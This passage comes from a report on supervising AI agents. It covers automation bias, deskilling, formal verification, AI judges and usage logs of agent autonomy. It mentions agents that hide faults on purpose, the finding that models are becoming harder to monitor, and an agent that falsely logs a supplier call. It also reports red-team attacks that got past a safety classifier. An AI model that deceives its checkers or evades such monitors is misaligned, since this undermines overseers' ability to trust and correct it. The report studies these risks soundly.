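The tasks, people and faults also differed between experiments, so the rarity of faults may not explain the difference in catch rates. But faults would be rarer in a well-run office than in any of these experiments, so the higher catch rates probably overstate the share of faults that supervisors there would catch.

### When people overrule good advice

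A supervisor can also fail by rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied both failures with 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The professionals oversaw recommendations rather than an agent that acts by itself. The job and loan applicants were 528 members of the public who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to repay. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and earned money according to how well a chosen applicant had done.

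About a third of the professionals chose without AI. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from an AI that used both, favouring men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had and warned the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the two systems equally often, but neither very often. Even when one applicant's grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the professionals' behaviour as algorithm aversion, an unwillingness to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

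The unfair AI still influenced the professionals. Without AI, they favoured women. The fair AI removed this preference, while the unfair AI led them to discriminate against women. The fair AI did not reduce discrimination by nationality. The professionals overseeing the AI therefore failed to filter out the unfair AI's bias and partly undid the fair AI's neutrality.

This is consistent with the experiments in which people approved too much. The professionals could see each applicant's age, education, income and interview score, and they had their own opinions about what mattered. A tester facing her fiftieth permission prompt has no such opinion to compare with the agent's choice. People may defer to a machine when judging for themselves takes effort, and overrule it when they already have a view.

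In follow-up interviews, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and said they rarely found out whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* did better after seeing their results, which the researchers could provide in the same session because they had planted the faults. Such feedback is harder to give in lending, because a bank seldom learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan.

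## Whether supervisors keep the skills they need

People who can spot an agent's mistakes mostly learned to by doing the same work. Once the agent does that work, they may lose the skill from lack of practice, which researchers call deskilling, and newcomers may never learn it.

### The hard cases without the practice

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to a human operator, who monitors the machine and takes over when it fails. Taking over requires more skill than routine operation because something has usually already gone wrong, but the operator no longer gets routine practice. After years of monitoring, an operator who once moved a process to a new setting in a few smooth steps may overshoot back and forth like a beginner, and may be unable to tell whether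 an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction.

Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Operators come to understand a plant by acting on it and seeing what happens. They also need to know its current state. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn how the process was behaving, but someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time. Bainbridge warned in 1983 that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, and that nobody could expect later generations to have those skills.

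Air France flight 447 shows how this can happen in aviation. On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and despite a warning, the crew never recovered. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. France's accident investigation bureau found in 2012 that the co-pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude. The autopilot normally did that part of the flying, so they had never acquired the skill in the first place. Confusing cues in the cockpit and poor teamwork also contributed.

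### Doctors before and after AI

Accidents like this are too rare to show how fast skills fade, but hospitals track what their doctors find in colonoscopies. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of skill is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

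In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres did without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). Its search found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians.

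The study didn't randomize when the doctors started using AI, so a change in patients or season, or an existing trend, could explain some of the fall. The fall remained after statistical adjustment, but adjustment can't account for differences that nobody recorded. The size of the fall is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they gave it up. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, which is easier to record than adenomas but a less well-tested measure:

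| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experienced doctors** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| **Inexperienced doctors** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The rise with AI was statistically significant only for the inexperienced doctors. For the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with anything from a lasting fall of about five points to a rise of about two.

The two studies can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when their unaided work got worse, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may wear off after people give up the AI. That would reassure a hospital that withdraws the software, but not a manager who has to take over from an agent for an afternoon when something goes wrong. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied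 on it much.

In both countries the doctors still handled the camera and inspected the bowel themselves. An agent that takes over a whole task leaves its supervisors with much less practice, so they may lose more skill than these studies suggest.

### Learning with an assistant

Anthropic researchers tested how AI affects people who are still learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half of them, chosen at random, could ask a chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

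In Shen and Tamkin's study, the group that used AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 than the group that didn't, a gap of about 15 percentage points, which they report as 17%. The AI group wasn't significantly faster on average, though all of its members finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI did not. The score gap was largest on questions about finding and explaining errors, skills close to those a supervisor needs. The people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves, which probably taught them how.

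How people used the assistant seemed to matter. The four who had it write everything averaged 39% on the quiz, while the seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%, about the same as the group without AI. But participants chose how to use it, so the better learners may have asked better questions. They also took the quiz straight after the task, so it didn't measure what they remembered a month later. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, although more than half had at least seven years of coding experience.

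In the closest thing to a replication, *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computing students built a small web game, either with an agent that edited their code or with a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The agent group built better games in less time but understood their own code much less well. When both groups then extended their games without the agent, the agent group did only slightly better, and that advantage came from starting with better code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse. The study tested whether students understood their own program, which is narrower than learning a new skill.

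Other experiments found that AI helps people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it. Students who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without AI straight afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later. Contractor and Reyes also reviewed 14 other experiments, in which AI improved learning by an average of 0.19 standard deviations. In programming, though, *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) found that AI had essentially no effect on learning when students took the exam without AI.

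Contractor and Reyes explain the mixed results by distinguishing two uses of AI. As a tutor, it makes an hour of study more productive, but when it does the assignment, the student has less reason to study. Most of the students in their study who used AI had it explain things, while 9% simply had it do the work. Those 9% got high marks on the essays they wrote with AI, but a week later, without it, they wrote no better than students who had never had it.

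The instructions and pay may also have mattered. Contractor and Reyes's students had a set time to learn and earned more if they did well, whereas Shen and Tamkin paid their programmers a flat fee and told them to work as fast as possible. An employee with a deadline is more like the programmers. Agents also make it very easy to hand over work. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a logic-puzzle experiment in which people asked for AI help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked for it did worse once it was gone.

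Experience may partly protect people's skills when they use AI. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of patent lawyers in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior lawyers but not of junior ones. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers and found slower growth in skill where there were signs that AI was replacing practice, except among members of elite teams. If this pattern is general, the effect of AI on today's experts is a poor guide to how well the next generation will learn.

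### Fewer beginners

Beginners also need someone to employ them while they learn. Catalini and colleagues' model predicts a shortage of experts once agents take over junior work. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) argues that today's gains from AI depend on experts who developed their judgement before it existed.

The main evidence comes from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to other young workers, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The fall was concentrated in occupations where AI replaces tasks instead of helping people do them. An August 2026 update by Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a simpler comparison, which put the gap at 15% in July 2025 and 19% in June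 2026. The gap is relative to less exposed young workers, so it isn't the share of exposed workers who lost their jobs. If employment of the less exposed group had grown by 10%, a 19% gap would mean that employment in the exposed group had shrunk by about 11%.

Rising interest rates and the end of the technology industry's pandemic hiring boom could also have hurt young programmers. The 2025 version's result holds without technology firms and after allowing for shocks that hit a whole firm, which partly answers this objection. But the update has weaknesses, and *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”*, by the Chinese commentator 冷眸 (2026), summarises them. The gap shrinks after controlling for education, part of it began before generative AI was widespread, and it is larger than in some national surveys. It also depends more on the choice of statistical model once the analysis allows for changes in each firm's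 overall hiring.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no sign of the problem in US unemployment figures. Recent graduates were no more likely to be unemployed in summer 2026 than in earlier summers, and their position had not significantly worsened relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. This doesn't settle whether there will be enough supervisors, because a graduate who can't find a programming job and manages a shop instead counts as employed but won't learn to review code.

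Enrolment in US computing degrees fell in autumn 2026, which may be partly a reaction to AI and partly a correction after an earlier boom. If enrolment falls too far, higher pay for experts should eventually draw students back, but those students will need years of study and work to become good reviewers.

### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi go further than Bainbridge, arguing that current agents both fail to support oversight and make people worse at it. Users have to pursue their own goal while checking a long series of steps that the agent produces faster than they can read. They get used to approving steps, lose track of what the agent is doing and practise the underlying skills less.

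They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may take a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well and train the next version on it. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which will make the next users even less careful.

The loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a risk rather than something they have observed. Much of their evidence on skills comes from self-reports and studies of chatbots, including one that measured brain activity during essay writing. The Norwegian trial is evidence against a general rule that people who use AI lose their skills for good. The case for skill loss is stronger for someone who only approves an agent's actions, because she gets even less practice than a doctor who works with AI on the screen.

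Mitchell and colleagues recommend changes to agents and workplaces. An agent could ask a reviewer to record her own decision before it shows her its recommendation, or group related actions so that she can judge them together. Employers could have staff regularly do the work without AI, rotate them between tasks, and make sure that nobody approves an action they would gain from. They could also plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, and give a break or more training to those who miss too many.

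Bainbridge warned against making a machine fail more often to keep its operator alert, because the operator would stop trusting it. Planted errors could also reduce supervisors' trust in AI agents, although trusting today's agents a little less might be an improvement. Planted errors also give supervisors feedback that they rarely get from ordinary work. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring supervisors this way is workplace surveillance, which an employer could misuse to rate staff.

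### Supervising without doing the work

Perhaps supervisors don't need to be able to do the work themselves, but a firm whose agents have replaced its specialists may have nobody who can judge it. Few people who use accounting software could keep the books by hand, and a hospital director can't perform most of the hospital's operations. The director, though, relies on surgeons to judge other surgeons. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, students who knew more about web programming understood the agent's code better but didn't produce better games, so an employer who looked only at the finished games would have missed the difference in understanding.

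Reviewing is partly a separate skill that people can practise directly, as the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study did within a single session. But Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching alone would be enough, because people understand and remember little of what they never use.

Pilots keep up rare skills in simulators, and offices could do something similar at low cost. An accountant could check old invoices that included known frauds, and a loan officer could judge ten-year-old applications and learn the same day which borrowers had repaid. But a simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore recommended using simulators to teach general strategies, with events that only the trainer knows about. The simulator training of Flight 447's co-pilots hadn't covered the kind of flying they needed that night.

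Preserving skills needn't cost much compared with what automation saves. Suppose a firm's agents do the work of 100 clerks and four people review it. If each reviewer spends one day a week processing invoices by hand, the firm gives up 0.8 of a clerk's labor. If reviewers stay for 20 years and take five years to train, the firm also needs one trainee at any time. At a clerk's wage, the practice and the training together would cost less than 2% of the old payroll.

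The harder problem is that a competitor can skip the training and hire reviewers once they are qualified. Airlines have the same incentive, but aviation regulators require all of them to keep training and testing their pilots, while most office work has no similar rule.

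## Whether machines can do the checking

A firm would need fewer skilled reviewers if machines checked its agents' work and people only set the standards. Machines can check work in three main ways. A mathematical proof can show that a program meets a written specification on every input the proof covers. An automated test runs the program on some inputs and compares the results with the right answers. An AI model can judge the work, as the classifier that outperformed Anthropic's human testers did. Proof gives the strongest assurance but can check the smallest share of work, while an AI model can produce a judgment on almost any work.

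### Proofs about software

In formal verification, people or AI models prove that a program does what its specification requires. Suppose a payments program must never pay the same invoice twice. A tester could try a thousand batches of invoices, but a proof covers every possible batch. The proof consists of many small logical steps, and a separate program called a proof checker confirms that each step is valid.

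AI is well suited to writing such proofs because nobody has to trust the model that wrote them. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model invents nonsense, since the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is a small, verified program. People don't need to read the proof, which may be far too long to read.

Formal verification used to cost too much for almost all ordinary software. The best-known example is seL4, a kernel (the core of an operating system) with 8,700 lines of code. Its proof runs to 200,000 lines and took 20 person-years, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), a summary of Kleppmann's argument.

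In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents this as an answer to AI that can now easily find and exploit bugs. The work took a few weeks. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

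The libraries already had "fuzz tests", which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see if it crashes. Instead of writing a new specification for each library, the team turned each test into a claim about all inputs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the claim as follows: for any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all. While attempting the proofs, Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

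The comparison with seL4 makes the new project look more impressive than it is. The new project's effort is measured in weeks of a team's time rather than person-years, and its proofs mostly establish much less. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does exactly what its specification says, while a library that never crashes can still give wrong answers. But AI does reduce the human effort needed. In Theorem's *lf-lean*, AI produced verified translations of all 1,276 statements in a textbook from one proof language to another, with about two person-days of human effort. Theorem estimates that the job would have taken 2.75 person-years by hand.

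The proofs also depend on a simplified model of the computer. They assume that the program does one thing at a time on a RISC-V chip, and they don't cover faulty hardware. Most office computers and servers use x86 chips, which are harder to model. Engineers are already working on proofs for x86. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports one that covers the whole run of a program.

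### Someone has to write the specification

If there is a proof that code meets its specification, nobody has to read the code to check that it does. Someone still has to check that the specification correctly describes what the program should do. For example, a specification for finding the largest number in a list might require only that the answer isn't negative. A program that always returns 0 meets this requirement, so a verifier will accept it.

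A high verification rate can therefore mean very little. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 write short programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, using other researchers' published method. On one set of coding problems, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs stated no formal requirement for their output, so the verifier had no such requirement to check. Only 1.9% had a requirement tied to a separately written specification. The programs weren't necessarily wrong, and the method's sample prompt hadn't asked for such a requirement.

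Vempaty and colleagues' own system requires that tie, but 11.5% of its verified programs on one set of problems and 14.8% on another still failed hidden tests. In many cases, this was probably because the specification left out part of what the problem required.

AI can write specifications too, but then someone has to check those. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from mathematics. Researchers gave an AI tool the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. (The right answer is 45.) In its formal version, the tool made *x* a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. In another study the paper cites, 89.5% of an AI agent's formal versions of graduate-level statements passed the computer's checks, but only 60.5% meant the same as the original. Tolmach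 and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying that experts are still necessary, but these examples don't rely on their opinion.

Most office work has no specification to check against, and Wayne (2026) points out in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that nobody can verify a property until someone has stated it. But the firm whose agent pays suppliers can state some properties exactly, such as "no payment above 5,000 euros without approval" or "no payment to a bank account that changed this week". Engineers could prove that the payment software enforces these rules whatever the agent tries to do, which would be a real gain in control.

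Other things the firm wants are much harder to state. It wants the agent to pay late only those suppliers who won't mind much, but nobody has listed them. Competent managers might disagree about who belongs on the list, and one complaint could change it. Even a clear requirement, such as paying only for goods that arrived, depends on what happened in the warehouse. A proof can establish that every payment has a matching delivery note, but not that the note is accurate.

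### What tests can catch

Testing requires less than proof because testers need the right answer only for the cases they try, but it can miss faults in the other cases. If a fault affects one input in 10,000, a thousand random tests will miss it about 90% of the time.

Automated tools also tend to miss faults that don't look like failures. A program can easily detect a crash, but software that ignores a customer's refund keeps running normally. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls these faults logic bugs because the software breaks an unstated rule about how it should work. Anthropic tried four ways of finding them with AI models, and the simplest worked best.

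Tests and proofs can make up for each other's weaknesses. Hidden tests exposed the faults in Vempaty and colleagues' verified programs. In the Anthropic project, Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it matched a formal description of the language. The team then ran 1.7 million random programs on both Claude's interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the differences were known edge cases.

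Offices have long used tests of this kind. An accountant who compares the firm's books with the bank statement will find a payment that the agent forgot to record, but she will miss one made on a forged invoice, because it appears in both records.

### AI as a judge

An AI judge needs neither a specification nor a list of right answers, so it could in principle check work that proofs and tests can't. The Center for AI Safety tried this on the 240 freelance projects in its Remote Labor Index. Its judge, built from a leading AI agent, opened the tested agent's work and the professional's work in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the tested agent's version.

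The Center first adjusted the judge's threshold until it accepted about as many projects as human evaluators had for four earlier agents, around 3%. It then used the judge on two newer models. The percentages correspond to these numbers of projects:

| | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.5** | 15 (6.25%) | 43 (17.9%) | 2.9 times |
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 20 (8.33%) | 45 (18.8%) | 2.3 times |

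People had rejected at least 28 of the 43 GPT-5.5 projects that the judge accepted, so a firm that relied on this judge would have sent its clients mostly bad work.

The Center for AI Safety explains that judging a project is demanding because the judge has to use professional software well and look at the work as a client would. Today's agents are weakest at these skills. An AI judge that can't reliably use 3D software, for example, will accept GPT-5.5's misleading bathroom picture.

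The judge ranked the models almost as people did, so it could help a firm choose between two agents or notice that one is getting better. But the firm couldn't use it to measure how much of an agent's work is good enough. The judge's accuracy on older models also didn't predict its accuracy on newer ones, so a firm that tests an AI checker once and then upgrades its agents can't assume the checker is still as accurate.

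AI judges may do better on other work. The Center notes that on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, an automated grader agreed with human experts only about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. AI can also be very good at finding faults in code. When Anthropic ran Claude Mythos Preview on 281 open-source projects, it reported 23,019 possible security flaws. Outside firms reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 90.8%, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. That figure doesn't measure how many flaws the model missed. There also weren't enough people to deal with so many reports. By 22 May 2026, people outside Anthropic had not reviewed the other 21,119, and only 97 fixes had reached the projects.

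### Checkers that miss the same faults

If one AI judge isn't reliable enough, a firm could add another. How much this helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose an agent makes 100 faulty payments and each of two checkers catches 80 of them. If their mistakes are unrelated, the second catches 16 of the 20 that the first missed, and only four get through. If both miss the same 20, the second checker adds nothing. In general, the share of faults that escape is

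*m*₁ × *m*₂|₁,

where *m*₁ is the share that the first checker misses and *m*₂|₁ is the share of those that the second misses too. A vendor can truthfully advertise a checker that catches 80% of faults, but the buyer needs to know how many it catches among the faults that got past the checker she already has.

AI checkers may miss the same errors for several reasons. They may come from the same model, have learned from similar data, or lack the same skill, as with the 3D software. They may also rely on the same misleading information. If an agent falsely records that it telephoned a supplier to confirm new bank details, two checkers that read only its log will both miss the false entry. A weaker checker with access to the telephone records could catch it.

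Revising work until a checker approves it makes the problem worse, because each round removes the faults the checker can detect and leaves the rest. On the Remote Labor Index, an AI critic reviewed the newer agents' drafts. The faults that remained may have been mainly the kinds that another AI judge would miss, which could partly explain why the judge overrated the agents' work.

This evidence supports Catalini and colleagues' assumption that AI checkers share the blind spots of the agents they check, but it comes from one judge and one set of projects. Their prediction that checking will be expensive rests partly on that assumption. Checkers can share more or fewer blind spots with agents, and firms can reduce the overlap by using different models, information and methods. For instance, a confident explanation has no effect on a proof checker's result.

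A manager can't measure her checkers' shared blind spots by counting how often they agree, because they also agree when they make the same mistake. She needs faults identified independently of the checkers. She could plant some, or have a skilled person examine a random sample of the work that every checker passed. If that person finds five faulty payments in a sample of 500, about 1% of all the approved payments are probably faulty. The Center discovered its judge's error only because people had also evaluated the same projects.

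An agent might also hide faults on purpose, so a checker has to watch how the agent works as well as what it produces. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) concludes that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

### Which work is getting cheaper to check

Checking has become much faster in mathematics, where the rules are explicit and the whole subject can be represented in a computer. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes a computer-checked proof of one of the field's most famous results. It took 11 days, while experts can take years to evaluate a new proof by hand. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended and decide which results are worth having.

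Software is quickly becoming easier to check for properties that engineers can state in general terms, such as never crashing or never reading another user's data. Progress is slower in checking whether a program does what its users need. Much routine administration could also become easier to check, since limits on payments and access are easy to state and software can enforce them. People would still have to choose the limits and handle cases the rules didn't anticipate.

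There is much less evidence that machines can check design, research, advice and negotiation reliably and at low cost. An AI critic can improve a draft and point a reviewer to likely problems, but the Center's results are a reason not to give it the final decision. Someone who knows the work has to examine at least a sample, and someone with authority has to set the standard the work must meet. For the supplier payments, that includes deciding how many wrong payments the firm will tolerate and which suppliers can wait when money is short.

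## Records and surveys of how agents are used and supervised

Records of ordinary use cover far more people than experiments do, and the people in the records have real work at stake. The records can show how often people step in, but nobody knows how many faults the agents made, so we can't tell whether people step in as often as they should.

### How long agents run and when people step in

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Some come from Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow a session from start to finish. The rest come from agents that other companies build on Claude. Anthropic sees only individual actions by those agents, such as running a program or sending a message, and it analysed a sample of about a million actions. To protect users' privacy, it had Claude, rather than people, classify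 the data.

The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds before the agent finished, the agent asked a question or the user interrupted. The longest turns grew, however. In October 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes, and by January 2026 that threshold had risen to more than 45 minutes. It then fell a little, perhaps because the number of users doubled and the new users had different habits. The rise was smooth even when new models came out, which Anthropic takes as a sign that people were also becoming more willing to let the agent run.

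Experienced users gave Claude Code more freedom but also interrupted it more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it take every action without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. Experienced users interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times.

Automatic approval and interruptions can rise together because someone who approves every action individually has little need to interrupt. Suppose the agent is about to edit the wrong file. A user in the loop, who is asked to approve the edit, refuses it, and the log shows a refusal. A user on the loop, who has automatic approval turned on, corrects the same mistake by stopping the agent during the edit, and the log shows an interruption.

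Anthropic takes the extra interruptions as a sign that experienced users are actively monitoring the agent. That is plausible, but experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more correction. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. The next, at 17%, was that Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. A user can notice that an agent is slow without reading its work. The heaviest users may also have been unusual from the start. The comparison covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions when the study came out in February had averaged about five a day.

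In the sample of single actions, 73% seemed to have a human involved in some way. Anthropic treats this as an upper limit because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, but was nearly always right when it identified an action as having no human involvement. At least a quarter of the actions therefore had no visible human involvement, though some customers may have reviewed the results later. Humans seemed to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, which have more steps to approve.

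About 8,000 actions in the sample, or 0.8%, seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Reversible mistakes also do harm if nobody notices them in time. If an agent enters the wrong bank account for a supplier, a clerk can correct it in seconds, but only before the next payment goes out.

A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), looked at who makes the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. These percentages give every decision the same weight, however important it is. For example, if a manager tells an agent to pay the suppliers by Friday, she has made the planning decision, but the agent's choice of whom to pay late might count as execution.

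In the same study, each instruction from someone expert in the task led to about 12 agent actions, compared with five for a novice. Experts were also about twice as likely to finish with verifiable evidence of success, such as passing tests. Long unattended runs are therefore not necessarily a sign of neglect.

### Automatic review as the default

By the summer of 2026, many users had stopped relying on permission prompts. They still rejected 39% of plans but approved 97% of prompts. Anthropic reported in August that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. Among active users of the command-line version, 49.5% had written a standing rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything.

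From 14 August, new sessions for individual and team subscribers started by default in "auto mode", which replaces the prompts with the classifier from Anthropic's experiment. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the prompts return. In late October, Anthropic extended this default to most of its other Claude apps.

How much control people lost depends on how closely they had been supervising the agent. Developers who read every command lost a safeguard unless they switched the prompts back on. Auto mode probably gave more protection to those who approved everything, since in that experiment the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than people did. It also helped those who had written very broad rules, because it sets such rules aside. People who had chosen to bypass all checks could keep that setting.

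Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This difference doesn't establish that auto mode is safer, because the percentages also depend on the number of false alarms. For example, if each mode had ten seriously harmful sessions among 160 flagged manual sessions and 420 flagged auto sessions, the percentages would be about the same as Anthropic's. Users also chose their own mode, and the more careful ones may have chosen auto mode.

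The change also gave Anthropic more authority in practice. Users can still write their own prohibitions or turn auto mode off, but by default the company's classifier determines which actions go ahead. A flaw in the classifier could expose every user at once, whereas inattentive people make different mistakes from one another, but Anthropic can also fix a flaw for everyone at once. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI safety, designed attacks to get past the classifier, which missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

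For coding, the new default probably replaced a weak check with a better one. Whether people's oversight improved overall depends on how they use the attention this frees. They could use it to review plans and finished work, where they seem to be more critical. But Anthropic also reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, so they have more finished work to review.

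### What the logs miss

Interviews can fill some of the gaps in usage logs. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

The developers did much of their supervision before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, and worked out a plan with it. They also split large jobs into small ones that they could test separately. Counting only approvals and interruptions would miss most of this work.

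The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues studied rarely watched the agent while it ran. This is compatible with Anthropic's finding on interruptions, but it casts some doubt on Anthropic's reading of them as active monitoring. Some developers noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run, and could have interrupted an agent they weren't watching. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that these developers saw little need to watch because they gave agents small tasks, so people who let an agent run for 45 minutes may behave differently.

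When the work was finished, many of the developers skimmed the code or accepted it because it passed its tests. Some judged the work largely by the plan and assumed that the agent had followed it. One said, "I don't care what it does in between." If this is common, the high rejection rate for plans is less reassuring, because an agent can carry out a good plan badly.

Developers also trusted the agent more when they knew less. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the lines "looked legit". A log would show a careful review. Another developer approved every line of serious software because colleagues would rely on the developer's knowledge of the code in meetings, but several checked prototypes only lightly. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to agents that produce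 more than people can read, although that need doesn't make the unread code any safer.

An agent can get a correct result by a faulty method. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study for the research institute Data & Society, describes a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on its own kind of work. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those across the group. Instead, it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin, and the agent would have passed if the scientists hadn't checked its method.

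Suppose the flies' average speed was 10 millimetres a second and the chosen fly moved at 10.2. The error would be only 2%, but it would be 40% if the agent picked a fly that moved at 14 from another group with the same average. The lead researcher called the original result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The equivalent in accounting would be an agent that reached a correct total by assuming that all invoices resembled the first one.

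More detailed logs don't necessarily solve this problem. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The messages came to 7,230 words, far more than most people would read to check an answer that names two cities.

The scientists in the laboratory were looking for faults, so they examined the agents' methods more closely than most users would. The study shows what kind of fault people can miss when they check only the result, but not how often such faults occur. Samir Passi co-wrote both this study and the one with the developers, so the two studies do not independently confirm each other's findings about the weaknesses of human oversight.

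### How widely people use AI and agents

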